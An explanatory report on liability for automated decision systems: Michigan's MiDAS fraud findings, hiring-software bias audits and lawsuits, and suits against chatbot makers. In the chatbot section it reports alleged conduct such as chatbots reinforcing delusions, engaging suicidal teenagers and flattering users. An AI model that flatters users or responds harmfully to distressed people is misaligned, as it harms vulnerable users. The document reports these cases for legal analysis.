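The court ordered the state to disclose the formula and stopped the cuts while the case went on. The disclosure showed that officials had fitted the formula to past spending after throwing out most of the records as incomplete or wrong, without checking whether the rest were typical. In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula was too unreliable to decide what people received, and that the state had to test it regularly and give people a proper way to challenge the result.

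The state could not simply withdraw the tool, as Houston had, because it still had to divide a limited budget among thousands of people. In a settlement that the court approved in January 2017, five years after the suit began, Idaho agreed to develop a new method, test it and consult the people it would affect. The work took years longer than the lawsuit's supporters had hoped. Taxpayers paid for it and for the old budgets, which stayed in place under the court's protection in the meantime. Requiring strict proof was slow here too, but most of the burden of the delay fell on the state, which had put an untested formula into use.

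### Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, a system that had cost about $47 million. It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and could issue fraud findings without any human involvement. It made errors partly because it spread earnings evenly over time. Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost the job, and honestly claimed benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. The system would divide the $6,500 by 13 and record the person as having hidden $500 in each of those eight weeks.

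MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person did not answer within about ten days, it recorded fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum, and the state collected it by seizing tax refunds and wages.

Michigan later reviewed 22,427 decisions that the system had made alone and found that 93% were wrong. Counting cases in which staff were also involved, the system had falsely accused about 40,000 people, some of whom went bankrupt.

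The agency stopped the automatic decisions in 2015, a few months after a group of claimants sued in federal court, so the threat of a ruling seems to have been enough to make it stop. It kept MiDAS but had staff make the fraud decisions, and in 2022 it hired the consultancy Deloitte to replace the system for about $78 million. The state refunded about $21 million, but victims also wanted damages for their losses. Michigan's Supreme Court did not rule until 2022 that they could seek damages from the state for breaches of its constitution. A $20 million settlement followed, and a judge gave it final approval in 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS started.

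### Why the vendors were hard to sue

Some of the accused also sued the system's suppliers. The defendants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* included FAST Enterprises, which built the core of MiDAS, and SAS, which supplied fraud-detection software. The plaintiffs argued that the companies had helped take their money without due process.

The Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a private company can breach it only if a court treats the company as acting for the state. In 2018 the trial judge refused to dismiss the due process claims against the vendors, because they might have worked closely enough with the agency to count as acting for the state, but no jury decided what they owed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that similar claims against agency officials could go ahead, though in 2023 it ruled for the officials still in the case.

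People harmed by government software can easily be left without compensation. Federal courts generally cannot order a state to pay damages, and officials are immune unless they broke clearly established law. The vendor has no contract with the victims and can say that the state made the decisions. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz describe this gap in Columbia Law Review's *Common Law for the Age of AI* (2019). They note that states often disclaim responsibility for systems they bought and don't understand, and they propose that courts treat vendors as state actors when their AI systems directly influence government decisions.

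Their proposal would make the vendor bear more of the harm its software causes, a share that was close to zero in Michigan until the lawsuits began. It could also drive small suppliers out of the market or make them charge more, as happened with the suppliers of implant materials. A state could get part of the same effect with a contract that withholds payment until the software passes a test or requires the vendor to repay wrongly collected penalties.

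### Why DNA testing improved and the others did not

| Tool | Could testers know the right answer? | Who paid for better evidence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA matching | Yes, with samples of known origin | Mostly federal agencies and public laboratories | Much better testing |
| Mixed-DNA software | Yes, with mixtures made in a laboratory | Vendors and public laboratories | More testing, mostly secret code |
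| Bite marks | Yes, but few people tried | Almost nobody | Little improvement |
| Houston's teacher scores | No agreed answer | Nobody | Dropped |
| Idaho's budgets | Partly, by assessing people's needs again | The state, after it lost | New method |
| Michigan's fraud findings | Yes, by rereading the files | The state, after the harm | Staff decisions, then a new system |

A laboratory can mix blood from two volunteers and check whether a DNA test identifies them, so a scientist who finds an error can also show that a fix works. Researchers have no such check for a teacher's true effect on a class. They can only compare one estimate with another, so a company that improved its formula for scoring teachers would have trouble proving it.

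However, being able to check a system's results did not ensure that anyone would. Michigan could have checked its fraud findings at any time but did so only after people sued. DNA testing also had customers who needed courts to accept it. The FBI and state prosecutors expected to use it in thousands of future cases, so losing one hearing threatened all of them, and they had public money to spend on preventing that. Houston, by contrast, would lose little by dropping its teacher scores.

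The rulings also differed in what they required. Sheindlin accepted the science but rejected one laboratory's work, so Lifecodes and its rivals knew what to correct. They could also keep selling tests because most other courts still admitted them. DNA companies therefore had both the income that is essential under the tolerance argument and a real chance of losing in court if their work was poor. Defenders of that argument can cite the case as partial support, though public laboratories, which did not depend on sales, did much of the work.

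### The cost of waiting for proof

Critics say that strict proof requirements keep useful evidence out of court while experts argue over details. The dispute over DNA statistics supports them. In the example above, a 256-fold difference between two tiny probabilities would rarely have changed a verdict, yet some courts excluded the evidence for several years because scientists disagreed about it. The match rejected in *Castro* was correct. Delay can also hurt innocent people, because DNA evidence can clear suspects. Lawyers who took part in the Banbury meeting later founded the Innocence Project, which Banbury Center credits with 350 exonerations by 2017.

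New Jersey's attorney general made a similar objection in *Pickett*, arguing that the defence wanted proof that the software was infallible. In *Anderson*, Bove wrote that TrueAllele "may not be perfect, but most science is not". The alternative is often a human analyst, whose false matches Perlin put at between 2% and 6%. Similarly, principals had long rated almost all teachers satisfactory, whereas the economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff found in 2014 that pupils whose teachers had high scores of this general kind earned more as adults. A district that drops such scores may therefore lose information about its teachers.

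The delay caused by a demand for proof depends on what kind of proof the court wants. Waiting for every scientist to agree can take ten years, as it did in California, but a test on known cases can be very quick. If staff at Michigan's agency had reread the files for 20 of the system's fraud findings, chosen at random in the first week, they could have expected to find about 19 mistakes.

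## Hiring software and the market for bias audits

Even a quick check of hiring software for bias is risky for a private employer, because lawyers for rejected applicants may later use the results in court.

Many American employers use software that scores CVs, ranks candidates or rejects some of them before a recruiter reads their applications. Federal law forbids deliberate discrimination. It also forbids hiring methods that have a disparate impact, meaning that they screen out one group much more than another, without a good business reason. An employer usually has to test its software to find out whether it has a disparate impact. Legal pressure could therefore lead firms to test more, so they can fix problems before anybody sues, or to test less, so there is no record of the problems.

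### What a bias audit measures

A bias audit compares how often software passes applicants from different groups. It divides each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who pass, by that of the group with the highest rate. The result is the impact ratio. Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact.

| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
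|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 24 | 24% | 0.80 |
| White women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.60 |

The software passes 27% of men and 24% of women, a ratio of 0.89. It also passes 27% of white applicants and 24% of Black applicants. An auditor who checked sex and race separately would find nothing wrong, although Black women pass only 60% as often as white women or Black men.

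The ratio does not measure whether the software picks good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 without helping the employer identify the better candidates.

Software that gives scores instead of a pass or fail is harder to audit. New York City's draft rules compared demographic groups' average scores, and its final rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither method reliably detects bias. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, which includes 15% of the men and 5% of the women. The ratio under the city's final rules is 1.0, but the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.33. Anyone can check this arithmetic, which matters because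 Filippi and colleagues work for Holistic AI, a company that sells audits and would gain from stricter rules.

### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023 New York City has enforced Local Law 144, the first American law to require bias audits of hiring software. An employer may use an automated tool to hire or promote people only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fines start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

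The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave much open, including whether to test the software alone or the whole hiring process. An employer has no duty to act on a poor result. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

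For *Null Compliance* (2024), the largest check of compliance, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look at the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to candidates. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters also read the CVs can conclude that its software is exempt, and does not have to tell anyone. A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer has no such software, considers itself exempt or is breaking the law.

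Nearly all the audits that Wright's team found reported ratios above 0.8. Most of the software may treat groups similarly, but the published audits are probably skewed toward good results, because an employer with a worse result could stop using the tool or decide that the law did not apply. Some auditors have also described clients who paid for an audit and then, on legal advice, did not publish it.

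The city agency in charge has mostly waited for complaints. Auditors for New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the agency had received two in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

Each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation, and repeat violations cost up to $1,500 each, so a year of daily violations could cost about $550,000. If an audit costs a hypothetical $50,000, avoiding the fines justifies it only when the chance of paying them in full is above about 9%. Two complaints in two years suggest a much lower chance, and publishing a bad ratio brings a separate risk of being sued.

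The law created business for auditors. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the audit company Eticas describe building a program to automate the required calculations. They also report problems with the data's reliability and the number of demographic groups it covers. An employer that only needs to satisfy the city has little reason to pay for a more thorough audit.

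### *Mobley v. Workday*

New York's audits cover race and sex but not age or disability, which are both at issue in a major American lawsuit over hiring software. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells such software to thousands of employers. He claims its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

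Workday would not have been Mobley's employer, and its main defence was that its customers make the hiring decisions. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include the employer's agents. Mobley argued that Workday was an agent, and so directly liable, because companies had delegated part of their hiring to it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed that theory to proceed. She reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, recommended some candidates and rejected others, whereas a spreadsheet only applies a filter that the employer has set. Mobley had received one rejection in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Lin dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally.

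In May 2025 Lin let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over across the country. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), which involve disability discrimination and California employment law (Sunil 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights law did not apply. The judge called this "odd" and thought the argument would expose the company to the laws of every state and many countries (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). These rulings decide only which claims may go ahead, not whether the software discriminates.

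The agent theory moves part of the cost of a biased program to the company that can repair it. An employer can stop using the software but usually cannot change it, while Workday can, and one repair would reach all its customers. DuPont, by contrast, faced hundreds of implant lawsuits over a product it had not designed. Private suits also provide much of the remaining pressure under federal law, since President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

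There is little evidence yet that the case has changed how vendors test. In June 2025 Workday announced that outside assessors had certified its AI governance against an international standard and a federal framework. Preparing for such certification usually takes many months, so the May ruling probably did not prompt it. The certification also covers management procedures and does not involve comparing selection rates by age.

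Rival companies made clearer changes before any court had ruled on a vendor's liability. HireVue, which sells video interview software, said in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Pymetrics, a maker of recruitment games, paid academics at Northeastern University to audit its code, who confirmed that the company checked its models against the four-fifths rule before customers used them. Bad publicity and the hope of winning cautious customers probably explain these changes better than fear of damages.

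Amazon tested its own recruiting program, found that it marked down women's CVs and eventually abandoned it. The rest of the industry could not learn from the result until Reuters reported leaked details in 2018.

### Colorado's duty of care, delayed and repealed

Colorado went further than New York with its AI Act of 2024, the first broad state law to require companies to prevent discrimination by software used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June.

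On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI bias law. The suit makes six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case, arguing that the state was unconstitutionally forcing companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. This was the Trump administration's first step in court to limit state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

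Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcing the act, and on 27 April the court paused enforcement. On 14 May the governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the act before any of it took effect.

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Tell people that software will influence the decision, and explain a rejection within 30 days |
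| Testing | Impact assessments and a risk-management programme | None required |
| Known problems | Report discrimination to the attorney general | Vendors describe known risks to their customers |
| Rejected applicants | Could correct data and appeal | Can correct data and ask for human review where commercially reasonable |
| Effect of compliance in court | Presumption of reasonable care when the attorney general sues | No defence |

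The replacement act gives vendors less reason to test their software. A vendor must disclose the risks it knows about, so one that never tests for them has less to disclose. The legislature also gave the state's law department only $46,190 for the act in its first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

The replacement still keeps some pressure on vendors through ordinary discrimination law. Courts must hold the vendor and the employer each responsible for their own share of the fault, and a contract cannot make one pay for the other's discrimination. A Colorado applicant may therefore not need Mobley's agent theory to hold the vendor liable, provided the employer used the software as the vendor intended.

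Companies still cannot be sure when the new law will be enforced. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. But the court's order also covers any replacement passed this year, and protects companies from enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Enforcement was still suspended in October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). On 20 November, however, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) told companies to expect the January date.

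The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least 12 months after the final rules appear. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, have asked for stronger rules.

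Nobody appears to have published a count of firms that began or abandoned compliance work as the dates moved. The Chamber's request suggests that many are not ready, though a business lobby would probably ask for more time even if they were. Companies can have a financial reason to wait. Suppose preparing costs $200,000 if a company starts a year early and $300,000 in a last-minute rush. Starting early saves money on average only if the chance that the law takes effect unchanged is above two-thirds. Companies that waited in Colorado avoided paying for impact assessments that the state never required, so they have reason to wait again.

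### When a test result becomes evidence

Uncertain dates lead firms to postpone testing, and fear of what a test will reveal may stop them from testing at all. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) analyses this fear using the example of a company deciding whether to recall a product. A recall prevents future injuries, but past customers also learn from it whom to sue. Nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the company recalled it in 2001, but within a year it faced nearly 15,000 lawsuits. Ben-Shahar assumes strict liability because courts often judge a design using information that the maker did not have when it sold the product.

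In his model, a firm learns privately that its product may be harmful. Let *q* be the chance that it is, *V* the value of selling it for one more period, and *H* the injuries that its buyers in that period would then suffer. The product causes only a share π of those injuries, since people also have heart attacks, for example, for other reasons. Past sales are α times as large as sales in the next period. If the firm stays silent, it pays for the share π. If it recalls the product, everyone injured in the past sues and wins, including people whom the product did not harm. A recall is worthwhile for society when *V* < π*qH*, but the firm issues one only when

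*V* < *qH*[π − α(1 − π)].

Suppose *H* is $100 million, *q* is 50%, π is 60%, and past sales equal next-period sales. Society gains from a recall if *V* is below $30 million, but the firm issues one only if *V* is below $10 million. If past sales were 50% larger, the firm would never issue a recall.

The same fear makes research less valuable to the firm. If *V* is $15 million, a test that settled whether the product was harmful would be worth $7.5 million to society, because it could prevent the recall of a safe product, but the firm would pay at most $2.5 million for it. If *V* were $25 million, the firm would pay nothing, because it would keep selling the product even if the test showed harm. Ben-Shahar concludes that greater liability can lead to less safety research, contrary to what some courts have assumed.

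Hiring software fits the troubling part of this model well. A vendor may have screened applicants for years, and rejected applicants rarely know that a program made the decision, so few sue unless something reveals the flaw. However, a software company, unlike a drug maker, can repair its product without announcing that anything was wrong. The model therefore applies most strongly where the firm must publish its test results, as in New York, or where a plaintiff's lawyers can demand its test records.

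Employers that find a gap also face legal limits on how they can close it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates did well. The Court held that an employer may discard results on those grounds only if it has strong evidence that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. Federal law also forbids adjusting test scores by race or sex. A company can look for a better program before it adopts one, but a bad result on software already in use exposes it to lawsuits from applicants hurt by the gap or by the attempt to close it.

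Ben-Shahar's argument is theoretical, and some evidence seems to contradict it. Galasso and Luo found that medical device makers filed more safety patents while patients were suing them. But those companies were already in court and could no longer protect themselves by staying silent, so the argument and the finding can both be right.

Environmental law provides a closer comparison. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency began waiving much of the penalty for companies that found violations in their own audits, reported them promptly and corrected them. Many states went further and made audit reports confidential or gave immunity from fines. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if inspectors had visited recently or regulators had singled them out for attention. They later found that facilities that reported themselves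 went on to improve their environmental performance, though some may have been improving anyway. The results suggest that lenient treatment encourages honesty mainly when companies think they might be caught, which New York's employers have had little reason to expect.

A company that wants to test its hiring software for bias without creating evidence against itself can have its lawyers commission the test, because legal privilege may then keep the results confidential. The company can fix any problems without disclosing them, but it generally cannot use a good result in court while withholding the rest of the analysis. Applicants and other vendors learn nothing from the test.

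### Protecting firms that test

Ben-Shahar favours reducing the liability that follows a recall, partly by limiting how plaintiffs may use the recall as evidence. American lending law already does something similar. A bank that tests itself for discrimination and corrects what it finds can keep the results from regulators and plaintiffs. The protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending in people who pose as borrowers. Most bias audits would not qualify because they calculate ratios from existing applications. Extending the protection to bias audits in hiring would encourage more of them, but it would also deprive rejected applicants, who already have very little evidence, of the best they could get.

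A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets an agreed standard. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a California bill introduced that year, SB 813, which proposed this for AI developers that complied with standards set by outside bodies. Mills reports that California enacted the bill in 2026 and will certify organisations to check developers' safety claims. AI Frontiers warns of a shortage of qualified auditors and of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safer products. A safe harbour also removes the legal reason to exceed the standard, as in the economic model of self-driving cars. If New York's audit conferred immunity, the software in the earlier example would be protected from liability because its official ratio was 1.0, even though its true ratio was 0.33.

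A presumption of care is weaker, because a plaintiff or regulator can still overcome it with evidence. Colorado's 2024 act offered one to companies that did the required assessments, and it did not count software used purely for self-testing as discriminatory. Massachusetts gives employers a defence to claims of unequal pay if they have reviewed their own pay in good faith and made reasonable progress in closing the gaps. An employer that finds a gap and ignores it gets no protection, which answers part of the objection to safe harbours. But an injured applicant still has to prove that the company's assessment was poor, usually without having seen it.

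In California, by contrast, civil rights rules in force since October 2025 allow a court to consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Not testing therefore carries a legal risk, and an employer that found a gap and closed it can cite that in its defense. The burden would fall hardest on small employers, which depend on their vendors for the necessary data and may not get it.

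Mandatory audits prevent companies from choosing not to look for problems, and Illinois now requires them for the largest AI developers. New York's experience suggests that a mandate also needs to define clearly who must comply. If employers had to state publicly whether they use hiring software, a missing audit would be easy to interpret. Audits are also weakened when the company chooses and pays its auditor, because it can choose a more lenient one the next year. A regulator could instead assign auditors and receive the full results in confidence, publishing only a summary. Companies would object to giving a government agency evidence it could use to sue them, so the rule would probably need to guarantee reduced penalties for firms that fix the problems auditors find, as environmental law does.

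## Chatbots: product liability, defamation and changes to the products

Long conversations with a chatbot usually leave a transcript, so people harmed by a chatbot have better evidence than rejected job applicants do. Families have used such transcripts in lawsuits since October 2024. By June 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced more than 20 such suits, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Over the same period, chatbot companies changed their products several times, often within days or weeks of a new suit.

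### The legal questions that decide who pays

American courts have to settle three points before they can make a chatbot company pay for what its product told somebody.

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot a product? | The maker can be strictly liable for a defective design | The injured person must prove carelessness or deception |
| Is its output protected speech? | The First Amendment blocks many claims about what it said | Ordinary liability rules apply |
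| Does Section 230 cover it? | Most claims about what it said fail at the start | The company answers for the output as its own |

Section 230 is a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for information that others provide, such as a lie that a user posts on a forum. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so the law fits it poorly. The law firm Houston Harbaugh expects developers to argue that their software only summarises what people have already written. That argument is more plausible for a tool that condenses web pages than for one that role-plays a romantic partner.

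Stan reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, but the best-known ruling did not decide whether Section 230 applies. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that many of the early cases rest on claims that do not depend on Section 230.

Injured people can also win without persuading a court that software is a product, because negligence applies to services as well as goods. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts.

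### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that imitate real or fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to one based on *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October.

On 21 May, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of Garcia's case proceed. Judge Anne Conway had to assume at this stage that Garcia's factual claims were true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

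The companies argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that a company may defend its customers' rights, but she found that the companies had not explained why words "strung together" by a language model are speech. They had compared the chatbot with video games, which courts protect, without explaining what the two have in common. Conway drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes any expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI system. Conway was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that point, so the companies could raise the argument again later.

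On product liability, Conway ruled that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it conveyed. Courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products, and several have rejected claims that a game's story led somebody to violence. But Garcia also complained that the app was designed without age checks or any way for users to report problems or block indecent content, and that its characters were made to imitate human mannerisms.

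Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, rejects both conclusions. He argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the question is who is speaking. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling on speech. Goldman thinks nobody can discuss a defect in the app without discussing what it says. He also argues that an app cannot be defective for failing to check ages, because the Constitution forbids the government to require such checks. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025 by upholding a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify age.

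If other courts adopt Conway's distinction, it will affect where companies invest. Age checks, reporting buttons and time limits would reduce a company's liability directly. The legal benefit of improving what the model says to a distressed person would be less clear, because a claim about the words themselves might fail anyway. Yet Garcia's account of her son's death depends heavily on what the chatbot said.

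### Google as a supplier

Google had not released or run the app, but Conway let Garcia pursue two claims against it. The first was that Google was liable as a component maker. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if it takes a substantial part in building the component into a product and thereby makes the product defective. Conway wrote that the app's use of technology similar to what Google had published would not be enough, but Garcia also claimed that Google contributed intellectual property and supplied specialised computing without which the app could not exist. The second claim was that Google knowingly helped distribute a defective product, which Conway allowed because Google's own staff had studied the dangers of the underlying model. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported Google's reply that it "did not create, design, or manage"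 the app or any part of it.

Goldman fears that any company that lets others build on its model could become strictly liable for the results. It might then keep the model for its own products, leaving the industry even more concentrated. DuPont similarly stopped supplying implant materials, but it had little revenue to lose. Selling access to models is a main line of business for several AI companies, so they are more likely to restrict risky uses than to stop selling access.

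In *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), a lawyer suggests that AI suppliers forbid uses such as mental health care and make customers promise to cover legal costs. A small customer's promise may be worth little, as suppliers to Vitek, which made jaw implants, discovered.

Garcia's account also fits the judgment-proof problem. Google refused to release a chatbot that the two founders had built there, and they left in 2021 to start Character.AI. If Google held the product back because of its risks, that decision moved the risks to a company with far fewer assets. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google then rehired both founders in 2024 and licensed the technology in a $2.7 billion deal. Holding closely involved suppliers liable makes it harder for a rich company to benefit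 from a risky product while a poorer one bears the liability.

The parties settled, so no higher court will review Conway's order. The settlement filing of 7 January 2026 covers Character.AI, its founders and Google, who also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. Nolan reports that the filings contain no admission of liability. The terms are secret, so other companies cannot tell how much a similar death might cost them.

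### *Raine* and the later cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They say that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company let the conversations continue. They also allege that OpenAI shortened safety tests to release GPT-4o ahead of a rival, and loosened its rules on discussing suicide.

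OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes them as product liability actions. In one, the family of Zane Shamblin, 23, blames GPT-4o for his suicide (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought twelve cases together before one judge. The claims include reinforcing delusions (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, filed more suits in October, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. It expects the new suits to join that proceeding.

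Other suits test how far a company must go to protect third parties. A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI answered that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also raised a First Amendment defense, which she says cannot protect its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

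Google faces a similar case over its chatbot, Gemini, which a father blames for his son's delusions and suicide (O'Brien, 2026). Google responded in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and that its safeguards guide distressed users to professional help.

On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the San Francisco families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. No American jury appears to have decided a case over a chatbot death by then, so everything the companies have done so far is a response to possible liability.

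### The state attorneys general

State governments can sue without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, in a complaint that also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Stan puts the possible penalties in the billions of dollars. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages.

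The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They also object to how OpenAI collects children's data and to models that flatter users to keep them talking. Iowa adds a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

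A company can respond to a deception claim by making its product safer or by promising less about it. Tesla did the latter, changing its wording when California objected to its marketing. The states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. If a court penalised OpenAI for breaking that pledge, companies would have a reason to keep such promises but also a reason not to make them. Several complaints rely on OpenAI's own published account of a security incident involving its agents, so the suits may discourage companies from disclosing such incidents, in the way Ben-Shahar's model of product recalls predicts.

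### What the companies changed

The main changes from October 2024 to February 2026 came in a period of growing pressure from several directions.

| Date | Change | Legal event before it | Other pressure at the time | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds helpline pop-ups, time reminders and limits for minors | Garcia sues the same week | National press coverage of the death | It had been investing in safety for months |
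| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a more restricted model for teenagers and promises parental controls | Texas families sue three days earlier | Texas attorney general opens an inquiry | Teenagers need a different experience from adults |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made GPT-4o flatter users | No comparable suit against OpenAI | Users complain within days | It had relied too much on short-term feedback |
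| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raines sue five weeks earlier | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry and Senate hearing | Work was already under way |
| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains ChatGPT to handle distress better | *Raine* continues | Press reports of delusions among users | More than 170 clinicians helped |
| October–November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s and adds age checks | Conway's order in May, new suits in September | FTC inquiry, a new California law on companion chatbots, a Senate bill to ban them for minors | It cited news reports and questions from regulators |
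| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages | Seven suits in November | The California law takes effect | It treats users as minors when unsure |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Most of the suits concern this model | Newer models available | Only 0.1% of users chose it each day |

Some of these changes cost little. Character.AI said that under-18s were fewer than a tenth of its users, so it could shut them out of its main feature and keep most of its business. In the standard model, this counts as leaving the riskiest part of the market. Retiring GPT-4o was harder than the 0.1% suggests, since 0.1% of OpenAI's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time was 800,000 people. OpenAI had first removed the model in August 2025, before the Raines sued, but customer demand worked against safety, and it restored the model for paying customers within days because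 some were attached to it.

### Measured effects

The only detailed measurements of OpenAI's retraining come from OpenAI itself. In October 2025 it reported that ChatGPT's default model followed the company's guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians hired by OpenAI also found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which answers were acceptable.

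OpenAI chose the tests and the standard. Outsiders got less reassuring results, though mostly for earlier versions or other features. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent two OpenAI models 120 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. It judged 53% of the answers from the newer GPT-5 harmful, against 43% for GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that the group had tested the model before the October update and through the developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections. A Washington Post columnist got around the new parental controls in about five minutes by opening another account.

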